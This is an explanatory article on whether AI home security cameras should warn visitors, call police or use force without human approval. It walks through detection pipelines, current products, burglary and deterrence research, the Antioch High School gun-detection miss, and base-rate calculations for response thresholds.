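# Should AI security cameras be allowed to call the police or use force on their own?

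## What happens between a camera seeing someone and a response?

A home security camera is a small networked video camera, often part of a doorbell or floodlight, that records activity around a house and sends alerts to the householder's phone. For most of their history, these cameras did only that, and a person decided what to do next. Manufacturers have since added software that recognises people, compares faces, describes a scene in a sentence and, in some products, speaks to the person on camera. Several American companies also sell monitoring, in which people at a security company, called monitoring agents, review alerts and decide whether to call the police.

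How much of the response the software should start by itself is an open question. If it gives a spoken warning to the wrong person, an apology is enough. Calling the police on the wrong person can do much more harm, and so can firing paint, irritant or projectiles at them. The answer depends partly on what the software measures before a response begins, so this section first describes the steps from camera to loudspeaker.

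### One visitor at eleven at night

Suppose a man walks up to a neighbor's front door at 11 p.m. with a parcel that a courier left at his house by mistake. The family is asleep, and their security system is on but has no record of his face.

The camera first detects motion by comparing successive frames or reading a heat sensor, and measures how much has changed. A sensitivity setting determines how large the change must be before the camera starts recording. SimpliSafe, an American alarm company, ships its outdoor camera with sensitivity set to High and lets the user lower it to Medium or Low. Swaying branches can trigger recording as easily as a person can, so the company advises mounting the camera away from trees and bushes.

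Next, a neural network trained on labelled pictures looks for people. It draws a box around part of the image and labels it "person", with a score between 0 and 1. The manufacturer chooses the score needed to count as a detection. If the cut-off is 0.6, for example, the system reports a person at a score of 0.83 but not at 0.55. A marginal 0.61 and a near-certain 0.99 lead to the same response unless the designer passes the score on to the later steps.

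Some systems then try to identify the person with facial recognition, which compares the face on camera with stored faces. The software converts the face into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the lists on file. If the distance is small enough, the output is a name; otherwise it is "no match". Matching is less accurate with poor images, and 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google had begun filtering blurry and incomplete shots out of users' face libraries to improve it. The output for the neighbour is "no match", as it would be for a burglar or a new babysitter.

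A vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images or video frames in words, may then write a description. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives "Person leaving package on porch" as an example. These descriptions are useful but sometimes wrong. Ring, a camera maker owned by Amazon, lists poor lighting, fast movement, overlapping activities, bad weather and distance among the common causes of error in *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*. A front path at night can easily combine three of these. Ring's phone alert also describes only the beginning of the activity, so "A man approaches the door with a box" could accurately describe either the neighbour or a thief who puts the box down and tries the handle ten seconds later.

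A sentence has no natural threshold either. To act on it, the software has to search it for certain words or ask the model another question, such as "Is this person a threat?" The result is again a label or a score with a cut-off that somebody chose.

Everything else depends on the judgement of threat, but current products base it on stand-ins that a camera can measure, not on what a person intends. For Ring, presence is enough. Ring's *Active Warnings* describes a feature of the same name that automatically plays a message when the software detects a person inside a zone the householder has drawn, provided that the current mode has warnings switched on for that camera. Alarm.com, whose camera platform local dealers sell and install, relies on place and hour. Its *AI Deterrence (AID) Autonomous Audio Response Service* suggests running spoken warnings on a driveway from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.,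 and in a back yard around the clock, because a householder may never expect visitors there.

Time spent in view is another stand-in. According to the *AI Deterrence Overview* from Surety, a company that sells Alarm.com's service to householders, the householder can set the first response to come 0.5 to 120 seconds after a person enters the zone. A second and a third stage can follow, each after a further 30 to 45 seconds of loitering. Ring's Unusual Event Alerts use rarity instead. The software compares an event with recent motion at that property and notifies the householder only when the event departs from the pattern.

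The neighbour looks suspicious on all of these measures. He is inside the zone late at night, he lingers while he wonders whether ringing the bell would wake the children, and visits at that hour are rare at this house. Presence, lingering and rarity probably have some association with burglary, but they have just as much with returning a parcel.

The last step is an ordinary rule, such as "if a person is in this zone in this mode, play this message". Alarm.com's *How AI Security Cameras Now Respond to Intruders in Real Time* (2026) gives an example in which a voice addresses "You in the dark jacket near the back fence" and tells the person to leave or the police will be called. The neighbour might hear something similar from an Alarm.com camera. In this product, video analytics, the zone and the timer trigger the warning, and the generated description supplies the wording. The description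 is the most sophisticated part of the system, and it makes the warning more convincing but doesn't help the system choose whom to warn.

### Errors, autonomy and the response ladder

The warning to the neighbour is a false positive, meaning an alert or response triggered by a person or event that is no threat. Every component may have worked as intended, since the detector correctly registered a person and the face matcher correctly found no match for him. Even a perfect person detector would produce this kind of false positive, because detecting a person does not determine whether that person is a threat.

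A false negative is a real threat that the system misses. Surety's account of its escalating warnings shows how a system can at least partly miss one. The camera keeps a separate timer for each person, and it may return to the first warning if someone steps partly out of the zone, stands completely still for a long time or moves into a scene that has switched to infrared. A prowler who keeps still in the dark could therefore get the mild first warning but never the stern one. Lowering a threshold usually means fewer false negatives but more false positives.

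An autonomous response is an action toward a person that the system starts without a human approving that particular action. The response is still autonomous if a human approved the general policy in advance. For example, a householder who switched on spoken warnings in March has not approved the particular warning that her neighbour hears in November, and she may be asleep when it plays.

The possible responses form a ladder, in order of severity:

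1. Notify the householder.
2. Warn the person aloud.
3. Sound a siren, often with flashing lights.
4. Bring in a monitoring agent.
5. Call the police.
6. Use force, as with PaintCam Eve, a camera with a built-in paintball gun.

A notification reaches only the householder, so the system does not act toward the visitor on its own until the second rung. The fourth rung is milder than a siren in one respect, since the agent might only watch, but it ranks higher because it lets a stranger who can call the police see live video of the visitor. Products also skip rungs or use them out of order. In Ring's monitored service, for example, the agent sounds the siren.

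### Where home products stand in late 2026

Several cameras from the main American home brands currently speak on their own, and some sound a siren without a person's involvement, but none of the companies here describes a camera that requests the police unless a person is involved.

Ring announced Unusual Event Alerts and Active Warnings at the CES trade show in January 2026. The alerts are the least autonomous kind of response, because the software only selects which events reach the phone and leaves the rest to the householder. Active Warnings are fully autonomous, but it is less clear how much analysis they involve, because the launch coverage and Ring's support page differ. SecurityInfoWatch's *At CES 2026, Ring and Amazon Push Security Into the Background* (2026) described computer vision that evaluates a person's location and behaviour and issues tailored warnings. Android Authority's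 *Ring camera owners are getting some major upgrades in 2026* (2026) gave a similar account. Ring's support page instead describes a pre-set message that plays when the camera detects a person and that the householder cannot change. The support page is the better guide to what a visitor will hear, since its purpose is to explain to paying customers how the feature behaves.

Virtual Security Guard, Ring's $99-a-month monitored service, adds human agents to this process. The camera first plays its automated warning. Software then filters the detections, and Ring sends an event to an agent "if something seems off", which doesn't specify what the filter measures. Under the standard responses in Ring's *Managing your events for Virtual Security Guard*, the agent tells a delivery worker or unknown visitor that the property is being monitored, sounds the siren if the visitor stays, and requests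 emergency services for package theft, property damage or violence. Agents can also override the automated warnings. The subscription covers 175 reviewed events a month, and extra events cost $0.99 each. A householder who uses up the allowance without opting in to extra events has no service until the next billing cycle.

In the Ring system, software alone decides whether to speak to the person on camera and whether a human agent reviews the event. The second decision deserves as much attention as the first, because agents cannot correct the software's mistakes on events that never reach their queue.

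In November 2026 Ring introduced two robots. Engadget's *Amazon finally launches the $250 Ring Drone Cam* says they patrol on a schedule or travel unprompted to a sensor that has gone off. The Drone Cam, a 165-gram quadcopter for indoor home use, is due to ship on 27 January 2027, but Cybernews' *Amazon’s Ring debuts $250 security drone to patrol your home* notes that it still needs authorisation from the US radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. The Rover Cam, a $1,000 wheeled robot for businesses with a siren and a light tower, goes on sale on 16 December 2026.

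Ring's drone carries a camera to the intruder, and the company counts its presence as a deterrent. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, says in TechRadar's *It’s loud — we think that’s a feature* that the noise is intentional. TechRadar also described a possible case in which the doorbell detects someone outside and the drone takes off to shine its lights through the window. For the neighbour with the parcel, that would be an autonomous response somewhere between a spoken warning and a siren. The drone needs no approval to fly to the sensor, record or light the scene, but a person still decides whether to call the police.

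Alarm.com's AI Deterrence goes further than Ring's automated voice. The camera composes its warning from the person's clothing and position, and Alarm.com says the warnings "create the impression of a live operator response". With the escalating version, Surety's customers can have the camera add its siren and lights at the later stages without anyone reviewing the scene. *CES 2025 Alarm.com Introduces Award Winning AI Deterrence AID and Perimeter Solutions* (2025) also describes a floodlight camera that can respond to a detected person or vehicle with red and blue lights and siren sounds. Surety states that the system may threaten to send the police but will not do so, and a visitor who hears the threat cannot tell whether a person is behind it. To get the police sent, the customer needs a separate plan with live guards or has to make the call.

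SimpliSafe lets its software do less on its own. In its Active Guard service, the software detects a person and tries to match the face to those the householder has saved. If it finds a match, the agent takes no action. Otherwise, an agent compares the person with the saved faces and, if needed, speaks, flashes the spotlight, sounds the siren, contacts the householder or requests the police. A human therefore makes every response the visitor would notice, and the software's main independent power is to keep the agent from acting. If it wrongly matches a stranger to a saved face, the result is a false negative, and no one responds. SimpliSafe advertises that an agent can assess and react in less than 30 seconds, which describes a possible response time rather than a typical one.

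ADT treats home and business customers differently. It offers Alarm.com's AI Deterrence to small and mid-sized businesses, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *ADT Launches Alarm.com-Enabled AI Deterrence for SMB Security*. For its ADT Blu home cameras, ADT says it receives video clips only during an active alarm and only if the customer has opted in, so a person appearing on the porch is not enough for an ADT agent to see the video. ADT's *The shift from smart to intelligent* (2026) describes 2026 as a year of preparation for proactive notifications based on anomalies the software detects.

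Google's cameras take little action on their own. They write descriptions, make recordings searchable by phrases such as "Unfamiliar visitor" and, according to Google, can notify the householder about people whose faces they do not recognise. The householder decides how to respond. The paid subscription also lists "camera automation", which presumably lets a camera event set off other devices in the house, so an owner willing to put in the effort could set up a siren to sound in response.

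### Why a home is not a school or a shop

Much of the evidence on automated detection comes from schools, shops and police cameras, but homes differ from these settings in two ways that affect almost every argument about whether cameras should act on their own.

Homes lack the trained staff that schools and shops often have. When software flags someone in a school corridor or a shop aisle, a guard, teacher or manager is often within a minute's walk and can look at the person directly and ask a question. At a house at 11 p.m., the family may be asleep or away. A remote agent sees the visitor through the same cameras that raised the alert, with the same poor light and restricted view, and has little else to go on. Ring's agents cannot open the householder's event history, which might show that the visitor is a neighbour who has come many times to water the plants.

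The other is the number of strangers with a legitimate reason to be there. A shop is closed at night, so a person inside suggests an intruder, and Alarm.com's suggestions for loading docks and shopfronts after hours rely on this. People the household doesn't know may come to a front door at any hour, including couriers, canvassers, meter readers, a teenager's friends, and drivers delivering food to the wrong address. Surety tells its customers to use the spoken warnings only where and when they expect no one. That is sound advice for a back yard at night, but it rules out most front doors for much of the day. SimpliSafe likewise warns against pointing enrolled cameras at areas of frequent household activity.

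The companies mostly leave the householder to deal with this. Ring's *Virtual Security Guard FAQs* advises anyone who is expecting guests, and does not want an agent to address them, to disarm the system. That works for a dinner party, but not for an unexpected visitor like the neighbour with the parcel.

Software error rates for recognizing objects and faces, measured in schools and shops, should apply fairly well to homes with similar cameras and lighting. But a home has no one on site whose role is to catch those errors, so findings about how often people catch them in schools and shops are a poor guide to homes.

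## What is the case for letting the system act without waiting for a person?

When a home is empty, nobody is there to respond to a break-in or to catch the camera's errors. Advocates of autonomous response argue that a burglar needs only a few minutes and carries on while the system waits for a person. They also argue that an instant response deters intruders, that someone can die if the system misses a real attack, and that the people who now raise the alarm are slow, expensive and sometimes prejudiced.

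Nearly all the evidence for these arguments comes from alarms, cameras monitored by people, and burglars' accounts of their own habits. This evidence is much more relevant to spoken warnings and sirens than to police calls, and it has very little relevance to the use of force.

### How much time the human step costs

Burglaries are short. Nee and colleagues (2019) recruited 56 experienced burglars, mostly through British prisons, and had them burgle a house in a laptop simulation, taking as long as they would in real life. They spent 8.3 minutes inside on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 minutes. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) cites a survey of 50 former burglars by Friedland, a British home security firm. They said the average burglary took just over ten minutes, and that breaking into a house with no visible security took as little as two. Friedland has a commercial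 interest in those numbers, but they fit the simulation reasonably well.

Police can arrive within that time if they treat the call as urgent. Officers in West Los Angeles take an average of 7.6 minutes to reach calls they attend with lights and sirens, according to a police presentation reported by local newspaper editor Shmerling. Seattle police reported an average of 7 minutes for their top-priority calls, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Woman witnesses terrifying home burglary from start to finish in West Seattle*.

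The figures for monitoring companies come from vendors. Deep Sentinel, which sells live video guarding, claims in *The Harsh Reality of Home Security & Alarm Response Times* (2024) that a conventional alarm company takes eight minutes on average to notify the police, because its staff first try to phone the householder, often two or three times. Deep Sentinel says its own guards act within 30 seconds, and SimpliSafe makes a similar claim for its agents.

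These numbers allow a rough estimate of what removing the human step would save. Suppose the camera notices the burglar as he starts forcing the door, he needs two minutes to get in, and his time inside follows a normal distribution with the simulation's average and spread. Suppose also that the police always arrive 7.6 minutes after the call.

| Who calls the police | Delay before the call | Burglaries still in progress when police arrive |
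|---|---|---|
| Software alone | None | 77% |
| A fast monitoring agent | 30 seconds | 73% |
| A slow monitoring agent | 3 minutes | 47% |
| An alarm company that phones the householder first | 8 minutes | 7% |

The percentages are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, and real burglars may well run when they notice a camera. Still, most of the gain comes from dropping the phone calls to the householder, and a fast agent can achieve nearly all of it. Removing the agent as well would help in about one burglary in 25. If agents are much slower than the companies advertise, for example because several alerts arrive at once, the case for automation is much stronger, though a company could also reduce the delay by hiring more agents.

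The table also assumes that the police treat an automatic call as urgent, which is doubtful. Police in most American communities give burglar alarms low priority because so few involve a burglary (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020, *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*). In Salt Lake City, officers once took 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm. Almost every burglar in the calculation above would have left by then, so the half-minute saved by leaving out the agent would make little difference.

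A human check can speed up the police response. Blackstone and colleagues cite figures from Southern California in the 1990s, when police took about two and a half hours to reach an ordinary alarm. Private guards reached the property within 15 minutes and, if they found a burglary, the police came within another 10, for a total of at most 25 minutes. These figures are old, but police still have a reason to respond slowly to unchecked alarms wherever false alarms outnumber real ones.

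Salt Lake City made a human check compulsory in December 2000, when it adopted verified response, a policy of attending burglar alarms only when there is evidence of a real crime beyond the alarm itself. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with similar cities that had not adopted the policy. They estimate that police responses to alarms fell by 87 percent a year and burglaries by 26 percent, and that officers reached calls of all kinds faster. This is only one city, and something else may have reduced burglary there in the same years. But if the human check gave burglars a useful head start, burglary would probably have risen.

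Advocates can point to some evidence that alarms help the police catch people. *Role of Alarms and CCTV in Detecting Non-Residential Burglary* examined 299 burglaries at non-residential sites and found that alarms and closed-circuit television (CCTV) contributed significantly to captures at the scene. According to the paper, the benefit of adding more systems would probably depend partly on how well the police could screen out false alarm calls. But a Californian study that Blackstone and colleagues cite counted 8 arrests from 16,000 alarm responses.

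The speed argument is much stronger for warnings. A warning needs no travel time, so a 30-second wait for an agent is nearly the whole delay. Someone who takes a parcel from a porch could easily be gone before the agent has opened the video. For a warning to do any good in that case, software probably has to start it.

### Whether an instant response deters anyone

For decades, ordinary home burglar alarms have sounded a siren without anyone's approval when a sensor trips and no one enters the code. The evidence on these sirens is therefore the closest thing to a track record for automatic deterrence.

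Some of the evidence on alarms is favourable. Blackstone and colleagues report that homes without an alarm were 2.71 times as likely to be burgled as homes with one, and that the siren accounted for 74.3 percent of incomplete burglaries. They also report that the value stolen from homes with alarms was about 74 percent of that stolen from homes without them.

These comparisons are observational, and people who choose to buy alarms may also have better locks, more watchful neighbours or more regular habits than people who don't. Blackstone and colleagues, who regard alarms as the most effective single measure against burglary, acknowledge British research which found that alarms gave less protection in 2008 to 2012 than in the 1990s, and may even have increased the risk. This could be because, for example, people fitted alarms after a first burglary, but the 2.71 figure clearly can't be assumed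 to hold for a new product.

A siren usually sounds after someone opens a door or breaks a window, whereas a camera may warn a person who is standing on a path. Even if every burglar ran from both, the camera would warn many more people who had done nothing wrong.

Burglars say that alarms put them off. UNC Charlotte's *Through the eyes of a burglar* (2013) summarises a survey of prisoners in three American states. About 83 percent said they would try to find out whether a target had an alarm, and 60 percent said they would look for another target if it did. Only 28 percent of the prisoners who received the questionnaire returned it, and what people say about their choices years later may not match what they did. The answers also concern how burglars choose a house, which suggests that a visible device or sign deters some of them before any software has to act.

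The broadest evidence on cameras comes from *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 40 years of evaluations. It found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime where CCTV was present. The effects were largest and most consistent in car parks, though crime also fell significantly in residential areas. Schemes in which people actively monitored the cameras had larger effects than passive schemes.

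That last result can be used to argue for cameras that respond, since a camera that reacts seems closer to active monitoring than one that only records. It is at least as good an argument for paying agents as for replacing them, because the monitors in those schemes were people, who could judge a scene and call for help. The settings also differed from that of a doorbell that speaks. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the large British evaluations, which covered government-funded schemes in town centres, car parks, hospitals and residential areas.

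None of these studies tested an automatic spoken warning, but a randomised experiment on being spoken to comes closer. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars*, Van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues (2020) asked 181 burglars from four Dutch prisons to scout a virtual neighbourhood for a target. Some came across a resident talking on the phone in his front garden, who ignored them, watched them, or walked towards them and asked, "You seem to be looking for something, can I help you?" The rest did not meet him.

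The burglars who met a resident rated the neighbourhood less attractive (3.11 on a five-point scale, against 3.55 for those who didn't) and thought they were more likely to be caught. Whether the resident ignored them, watched them or spoke made no detectable difference. Meeting a resident also didn't reduce their stated willingness to burgle there and then, which averaged 2.81 with a resident and 2.77 without. The title's claim that presence "deters" is therefore based only on how the burglars saw the neighbourhood.

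With roughly 45 burglars in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from speech, and a polite offer of help is milder than a threat to call the police. The experiment does suggest how a talking camera might work. If burglars worry that someone is there, a convincing voice could give them that impression, which is what Alarm.com says its warnings do. The effect may wear off once burglars learn that the voice comes from software and that often nobody follows up.

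There is a reasonable but untested case that automatic warnings would scare off some intruders, and a warning does fairly little harm to an innocent visitor. The evidence doesn't extend to calling the police or using force. A burglar who has already run from the warning isn't deterred any further by a police call he doesn't know about. None of the studies here measured whether burglars would stay away if they heard that a camera could shoot, though they may.

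### The miss at Antioch High School

Advocates also warn that someone may die if a system does not act on a real threat (a false negative). The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025 is a natural test of this argument, because the school had gun-detection software that raised no alarm before the attack.

A 17-year-old student entered the cafeteria at Antioch High School with a pistol and fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to the Metro Nashville Police Department's *Antioch High School shooting case investigative update*. He killed a 16-year-old girl, Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then killed himself. Axios' *Two killed in shooting at Antioch High School, including the shooter* (2025) reported that the shooting began at 11:09 a.m. and that two school police officers, who were elsewhere on the campus, reached the cafeteria only after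 it was over. NewsNation reported that the police were called at 11:11.

The district had spent about $1 million on gun detection software from Omnilert. A district spokesman told CNN that the system did not activate because of the shooter's position relative to the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was not visible, according to Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. Omnilert later told WPLN News, for *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, that the school ran the software on about a quarter of its cameras, including one in the cafeteria that faced a different part of the room. The company believes the student kept the gun hidden until he opened fire. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reported that in May 2026 a survivor, Antonyous Henin, sued Omnilert and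 a second company, System Integrations, over the failure.

The timing appears at first to support automation. Fraser told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and then sends a picture to a person for verification, and that an emergency response usually starts within 20 seconds. Even by the company's own figures, the human check could have taken longer than the whole attack.

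But removing the check would have changed nothing at Antioch, because the software produced no alert for a person to delay. If the gun wasn't visible to the camera, the remedy was to cover more of the room or to look for weapons at the door. The district has since done both by extending Omnilert to more cameras and adding a second detection system, from Evolv, that scans students as they arrive.

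If the camera had faced the right way and seen the gun as it came out, an automatic police call might have gone out roughly two minutes before the real one. That could save lives in an attack that lasts several minutes. The district's spokesman argued that Omnilert would have helped at Nashville's Covenant School in 2023, where the attacker walked the halls with a weapon in view. At Antioch, though, even the officers already on campus couldn't get there in time, so officers from further away couldn't have either. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, told CNN that such systems have "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting because shooters usually reveal a weapon only just before using it. His claim is too strong as a general rule, because some attackers carry weapons openly, but it fits what happened at Antioch.

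Only an automatic response already in the room could have interrupted a 17-second attack, and in practice that means force. A device that used force would have had to pick the shooter out of a crowd of running teenagers and recognise the police. To show that its software was working, Omnilert says the cafeteria camera did raise an alert later that day, when officers came in with their guns drawn. That detection was a harmless success for a system that only sends alerts, but a weapon acting on it would have aimed at the officers.

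Cameras can miss threats at a home too. A burglar can choose a side window that no camera faces, and a person can hide a knife or a gun on a doorstep as easily as in a school. Letting the software act alone fixes neither problem. A home is also less likely to face an attack that happens in a crowd and lasts seconds, since the usual threat there is a theft that takes several minutes. A lower detection threshold would catch more threats but also cause more false alarms. Omnilert's software has also produced false alarms, including one at Kenwood High School in Maryland that led police to a student who had no gun.

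### Slow, costly and biased callers

Without automation, a neighbour or passer-by often makes the call to the police, if anyone does. The software should be compared with that, rather than with an ideal guard who sees everything and judges everyone fairly.

The call to the police usually comes too late. *Impact of Single and Two-Officer Patrols on Catching Burglars in the Act* (Blake and Coupe, 2001) drew its cases from the 9 percent of burglaries in a British police study that people reported while the burglar was still at work. A camera that detected the other 91 percent would be a large improvement, but most of the gain would come from detection, which works just as well if the camera then alerts a human agent. Prompt detection doesn't guarantee an arrest either. In a West Seattle case covered by FOX 13 Seattle, a woman watched a break-in for 14 minutes, and the burglars left before the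 police reached the house.

People are expensive as well. Ring charges a monthly fee for its agents and caps the number of events they handle, whereas software can watch every event at almost no extra cost. A household that can't afford an agent may have to choose between an automatic warning and none. This is a fairly good argument for automatic spoken warnings, but a weaker one for automatic police calls, because the householder saves money while the public pays for the officers. Blackstone and colleagues cite an estimate that false alarms cost American police $1.8 billion a year in the early 2000s.

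Bias is harder to weigh. A resident who phones the police about a stranger has already decided that the stranger looks suspicious, and race, age or clothing can influence that decision. Software that warns everyone who enters a zone gives a teenager in a hood and a man in a suit the same message. On this point, the simplest products have the best claim to fairness because they don't try to judge who is suspicious.

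The advantage shrinks once a model judges who looks threatening, because it may have learned the same associations from its training data. People are also still involved after an automatic police call, since a dispatcher passes on the description and an officer decides how to approach the person. Showing that automation reduces bias would require comparing residents' calls with a camera's alerts at the same houses, and none of the studies above does this.

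Even if the model were less biased than the average resident, it would repeat its errors at every house that used it. Suppose a teenager delivers leaflets to 100 houses one evening, and two of the residents wrongly find him suspicious. If 40 of the houses have the same camera, and its model mistakes his delivery bag for a burglar's holdall, he sets off all 40. A second camera can't correct the first, because it runs the same model and makes the same mistake.

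Uniformity does have one benefit, because a company can test a model for this kind of error and correct it in every home with one update, which nobody can do with residents. But if the tests miss the error, the people on camera will be the ones who discover it. If the system only gives spoken warnings, the teenager has an unpleasant evening and perhaps complains to the maker, but if it calls the police automatically, officers could be sent to him several times that evening, each time with a report that he is a burglar.

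## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is accurate?

A detector can classify almost everyone correctly and still be wrong in nearly all of its alerts, because almost everyone who comes to a house is innocent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real threats, and the base rate is the share of all events on camera that are real threats. A maker can measure a detector's error rate on test videos, but precision also depends on the base rate, which varies with where the customer puts the camera.

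### A camera on the porch

We need a burglary rate for a worked example. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that there were 12.0 burglaries and trespasses per 1,000 American households in 2024. In 8.2 of these, the offender stole something or tried to. The rest were unlawful entries or attempts without theft. The estimate comes from interviews with a national sample, so it includes the crimes that nobody reported to the police, about 59 percent of the total.

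The rate has probably fallen since. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* reports preliminary survey results showing that burglary and trespassing fell by 25 percent in 2025, which would leave about 9 per 1,000. Burglary also fell in police records, by 15.8 percent according to a White House official in CBS News' *Violent crime plummeted in 2025, White House official says*. The 9 is rough because the survey has a new questionnaire. The new version puts property crime in 2024 at 138.0 per 1,000 households, according to The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows*, compared with 97.6 on the old one, and part of that gap seems to be vandalism. The example below uses a round figure between the two years' rates, 10 per 1,000, or 0.01 burglaries per home a year.

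Suppose, for illustration, that a porch camera sees 20 people a day, or 7,300 a year, and that any burglar also passes in front of it. Suppose too that the detector flags 95 percent of burglars and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people.

- False alerts: 7,300 × 0.001 = 7.3 a year
- True alerts: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 a year
- Precision: 0.0095 ÷ (7.3 + 0.0095) = about 0.13%

Only about one alert in 770 is real. A street of 100 such homes would get 730 false alerts a year and about one real one.

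An accuracy figure gives a buyer very little information because burglars are so rare. This detector correctly classifies 99.9 percent of the people it sees, but only about one in 730,000 of those people is a burglar, so a camera that never flagged anyone would be right more often.

Even if the detector caught every burglar, the share of its alerts that are real would rise only from 0.13 to 0.14 percent. To make half of its alerts real, the maker would have to cut false positives to about one in 770,000 innocent people.

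The assumed error rate is also generous to current products, because those that respond to presence alone would flag all 7,300.

Parcel theft is probably more common on a porch than burglary. Tapp and Coen estimate 79.3 other household thefts per 1,000 households, a category that covers taking property without meeting the victim. Many of these thefts must happen far from a front door, but even if all of them happened in front of the camera, precision would reach only about 1.2 percent.

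### A locked, empty house

Now suppose the family goes away and leaves a camera running in the hall. Five times a year, someone with permission, such as a cleaner or a neighbour who waters the plants, enters the empty house. The software misreads 10 percent of these entries as burglaries, which gives 0.5 false alerts a year. If it still catches 95 percent of burglars, and every burglary happens while the family is out, precision is 0.0095 ÷ 0.5095, or about 1.9 percent.

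This detector is 100 times as likely as the porch detector to wrongly flag any given innocent person, but its precision is about 14 times as high because far fewer innocent people pass in front of it. Moving a camera indoors, or turning on a response only when nobody should be there, can improve precision more than years of work on the model.

Ordinary burglar alarms have a similar record. RapidSOS, which sells software to emergency call centres, says in a press release for its automated call-answering product that more than 98 percent of American alarm calls are false, citing the International Association of Chiefs of Police. Intel's *ISC West 2025* (2025), which promotes AI security products, gives a figure of 95 percent for triggered home alarms. Both companies benefit from making ordinary alarms look bad. Still, Blackstone and colleagues counted 8 arrests from 16,000 alarm responses,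 which suggests that few alarms lead police to a burglar.

If 95 percent of alarms are false, one in 20 is real, compared with one in 50 if 98 percent are false. Some alarms counted as false may also have been real, since a burglar who runs from the siren may leave no evidence for the police to find.

The example's agreement with the alarm record shows that a precision of around 2 percent is realistic for an ordinary intrusion system. It isn't independent confirmation, because different inputs to the example could have given 5 percent or 0.5 percent. The evidence applies well to a camera inside an empty home, which is meant to detect the same event. A camera facing the street records many more innocent people, so its precision would probably be lower.

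### How sure the system should be before it acts

Responding to alerts can be reasonable even when most of them are false. Smoke alarms go off for toast far more often than for house fires, but people keep them because a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed fire. A rule for when to act on an alert therefore has to account for both the harm of a mistaken response and the benefit of a correct one.

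Let p be the probability that the person on camera is a real threat. Let H be the harm of responding to an innocent person, and B the benefit of responding to a real intruder, both compared with not responding. The expected benefit of responding is p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Responding does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If a warning to an innocent visitor does a thousandth as much harm as a warning to a burglar does good, H/B is 0.001, and the system should warn anyone with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being a threat. If a police call about an innocent person does five times as much harm as a correct call does good, the threshold is 5/6, or 83 percent. If the ratio for force is 50, the threshold is 98 percent.

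Nobody has measured these ratios, and reasonable people would choose different ones. Their order is harder to dispute, because an unnecessary spoken warning wastes a few seconds of a courier's time, while an unnecessary police call can lead to an arrest or a shooting.

The camera in the empty house, at 1.9 percent, is well above the threshold for a warning but far below the other thresholds. The porch camera, at 0.13 percent, is barely above the warning threshold.

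The result is much worse for a porch camera that warns everyone in its zone. Each year it warns 7,300 innocent people for every 0.01 burglars, so by this rule the warnings do about 730 times as much harm as good. By the same rule, warning everyone would break even where about ten innocent people appear each year. A fenced back yard at night might be such a place, which fits Surety's advice.

The formula also leaves out who bears the harm. The camera's owner gets most of the benefit of a correct response, while a stranger who never agreed to the system bears most of the harm of a wrong one, so an owner choosing the threshold alone would probably set it too low.

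The option of asking a monitoring agent first is another reason to set a high threshold for automatic police calls. The 83 percent threshold comes from comparing a police call with doing nothing. By the previous section's timing estimate, an agent's 30-second check lowers the share of burglaries still in progress when police arrive only from 77 to 73 percent. If the agent reliably stopped false calls, skipping the check would gain only about a twentieth of the benefit of calling the police and would still risk all of the harm. The ratio of harm to benefit would rise from 5 to about 96, and the threshold would rise to 99 percent. With a less reliable agent, the threshold would be lower.

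### How much more evidence it would take

Later evidence can change the 1.9 percent probability that the person in a first alert is a burglar. The camera may record the person forcing a lock, or greeting the dog by name. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the person is a burglar, divided by the probability of seeing it if the person is innocent.

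The calculation is easiest in odds, the number of real threats for each innocent person among the alerts. For the empty house, the odds are 0.0095 to 0.5, or 0.019. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence gives the new odds, and the system should respond when the new odds exceed H/B. For a police call, H/B is 5, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 5 ÷ 0.019, or about 260.

| Response | Assumed H/B | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed in the empty house | Likelihood ratio needed on the porch |
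|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken warning | 0.001 | 0.1% | None | None |
| Police call | 5 | 83% | About 260 | About 3,800 |
| Force | 50 | 98% | About 2,600 | About 38,000 |

Few of the clues available to current products have a likelihood ratio near 260. Suppose the software finds no face match for nearly all burglars and for a quarter of the innocent people it has flagged. "No match" then has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which raises the probability that a flagged person is a burglar from 1.9 to about 7 percent.

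Seeing someone smash a window is much stronger evidence of burglary. Suppose the camera reports this in 60 percent of burglaries and in one in 500 innocent entries that have already caused an alert. The report is then 300 times as likely in a burglary as in one of those innocent entries, which raises the probability of burglary to about 85 percent, just enough for a police call.

The second of those numbers matters most. Innocent visitors almost never smash windows, so the one-in-500 rate comes mainly from the software's mistakes, such as taking a dropped vase for a broken pane. If the software made that mistake once in 50 innocent entries, the ratio would fall to 30 and the probability to 36 percent. Even if a clue appeared in every burglary, its ratio could exceed 260 only if the software reported it in fewer than one in 260 innocent entries. For force, the limit is about one in 2,600.

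A designer could nearly reach a ratio of 260 by combining two independent clues with ratios of 16 each, since their product is 256. But clues from one camera are rarely independent. The poor light that stops the software from recognising the neighbour's face may also make her watering can look like a crowbar, so multiplying the ratios would count the same bad image twice. A door sensor or a call to the householder would add more than a second clue from the camera, because neither depends on the image.

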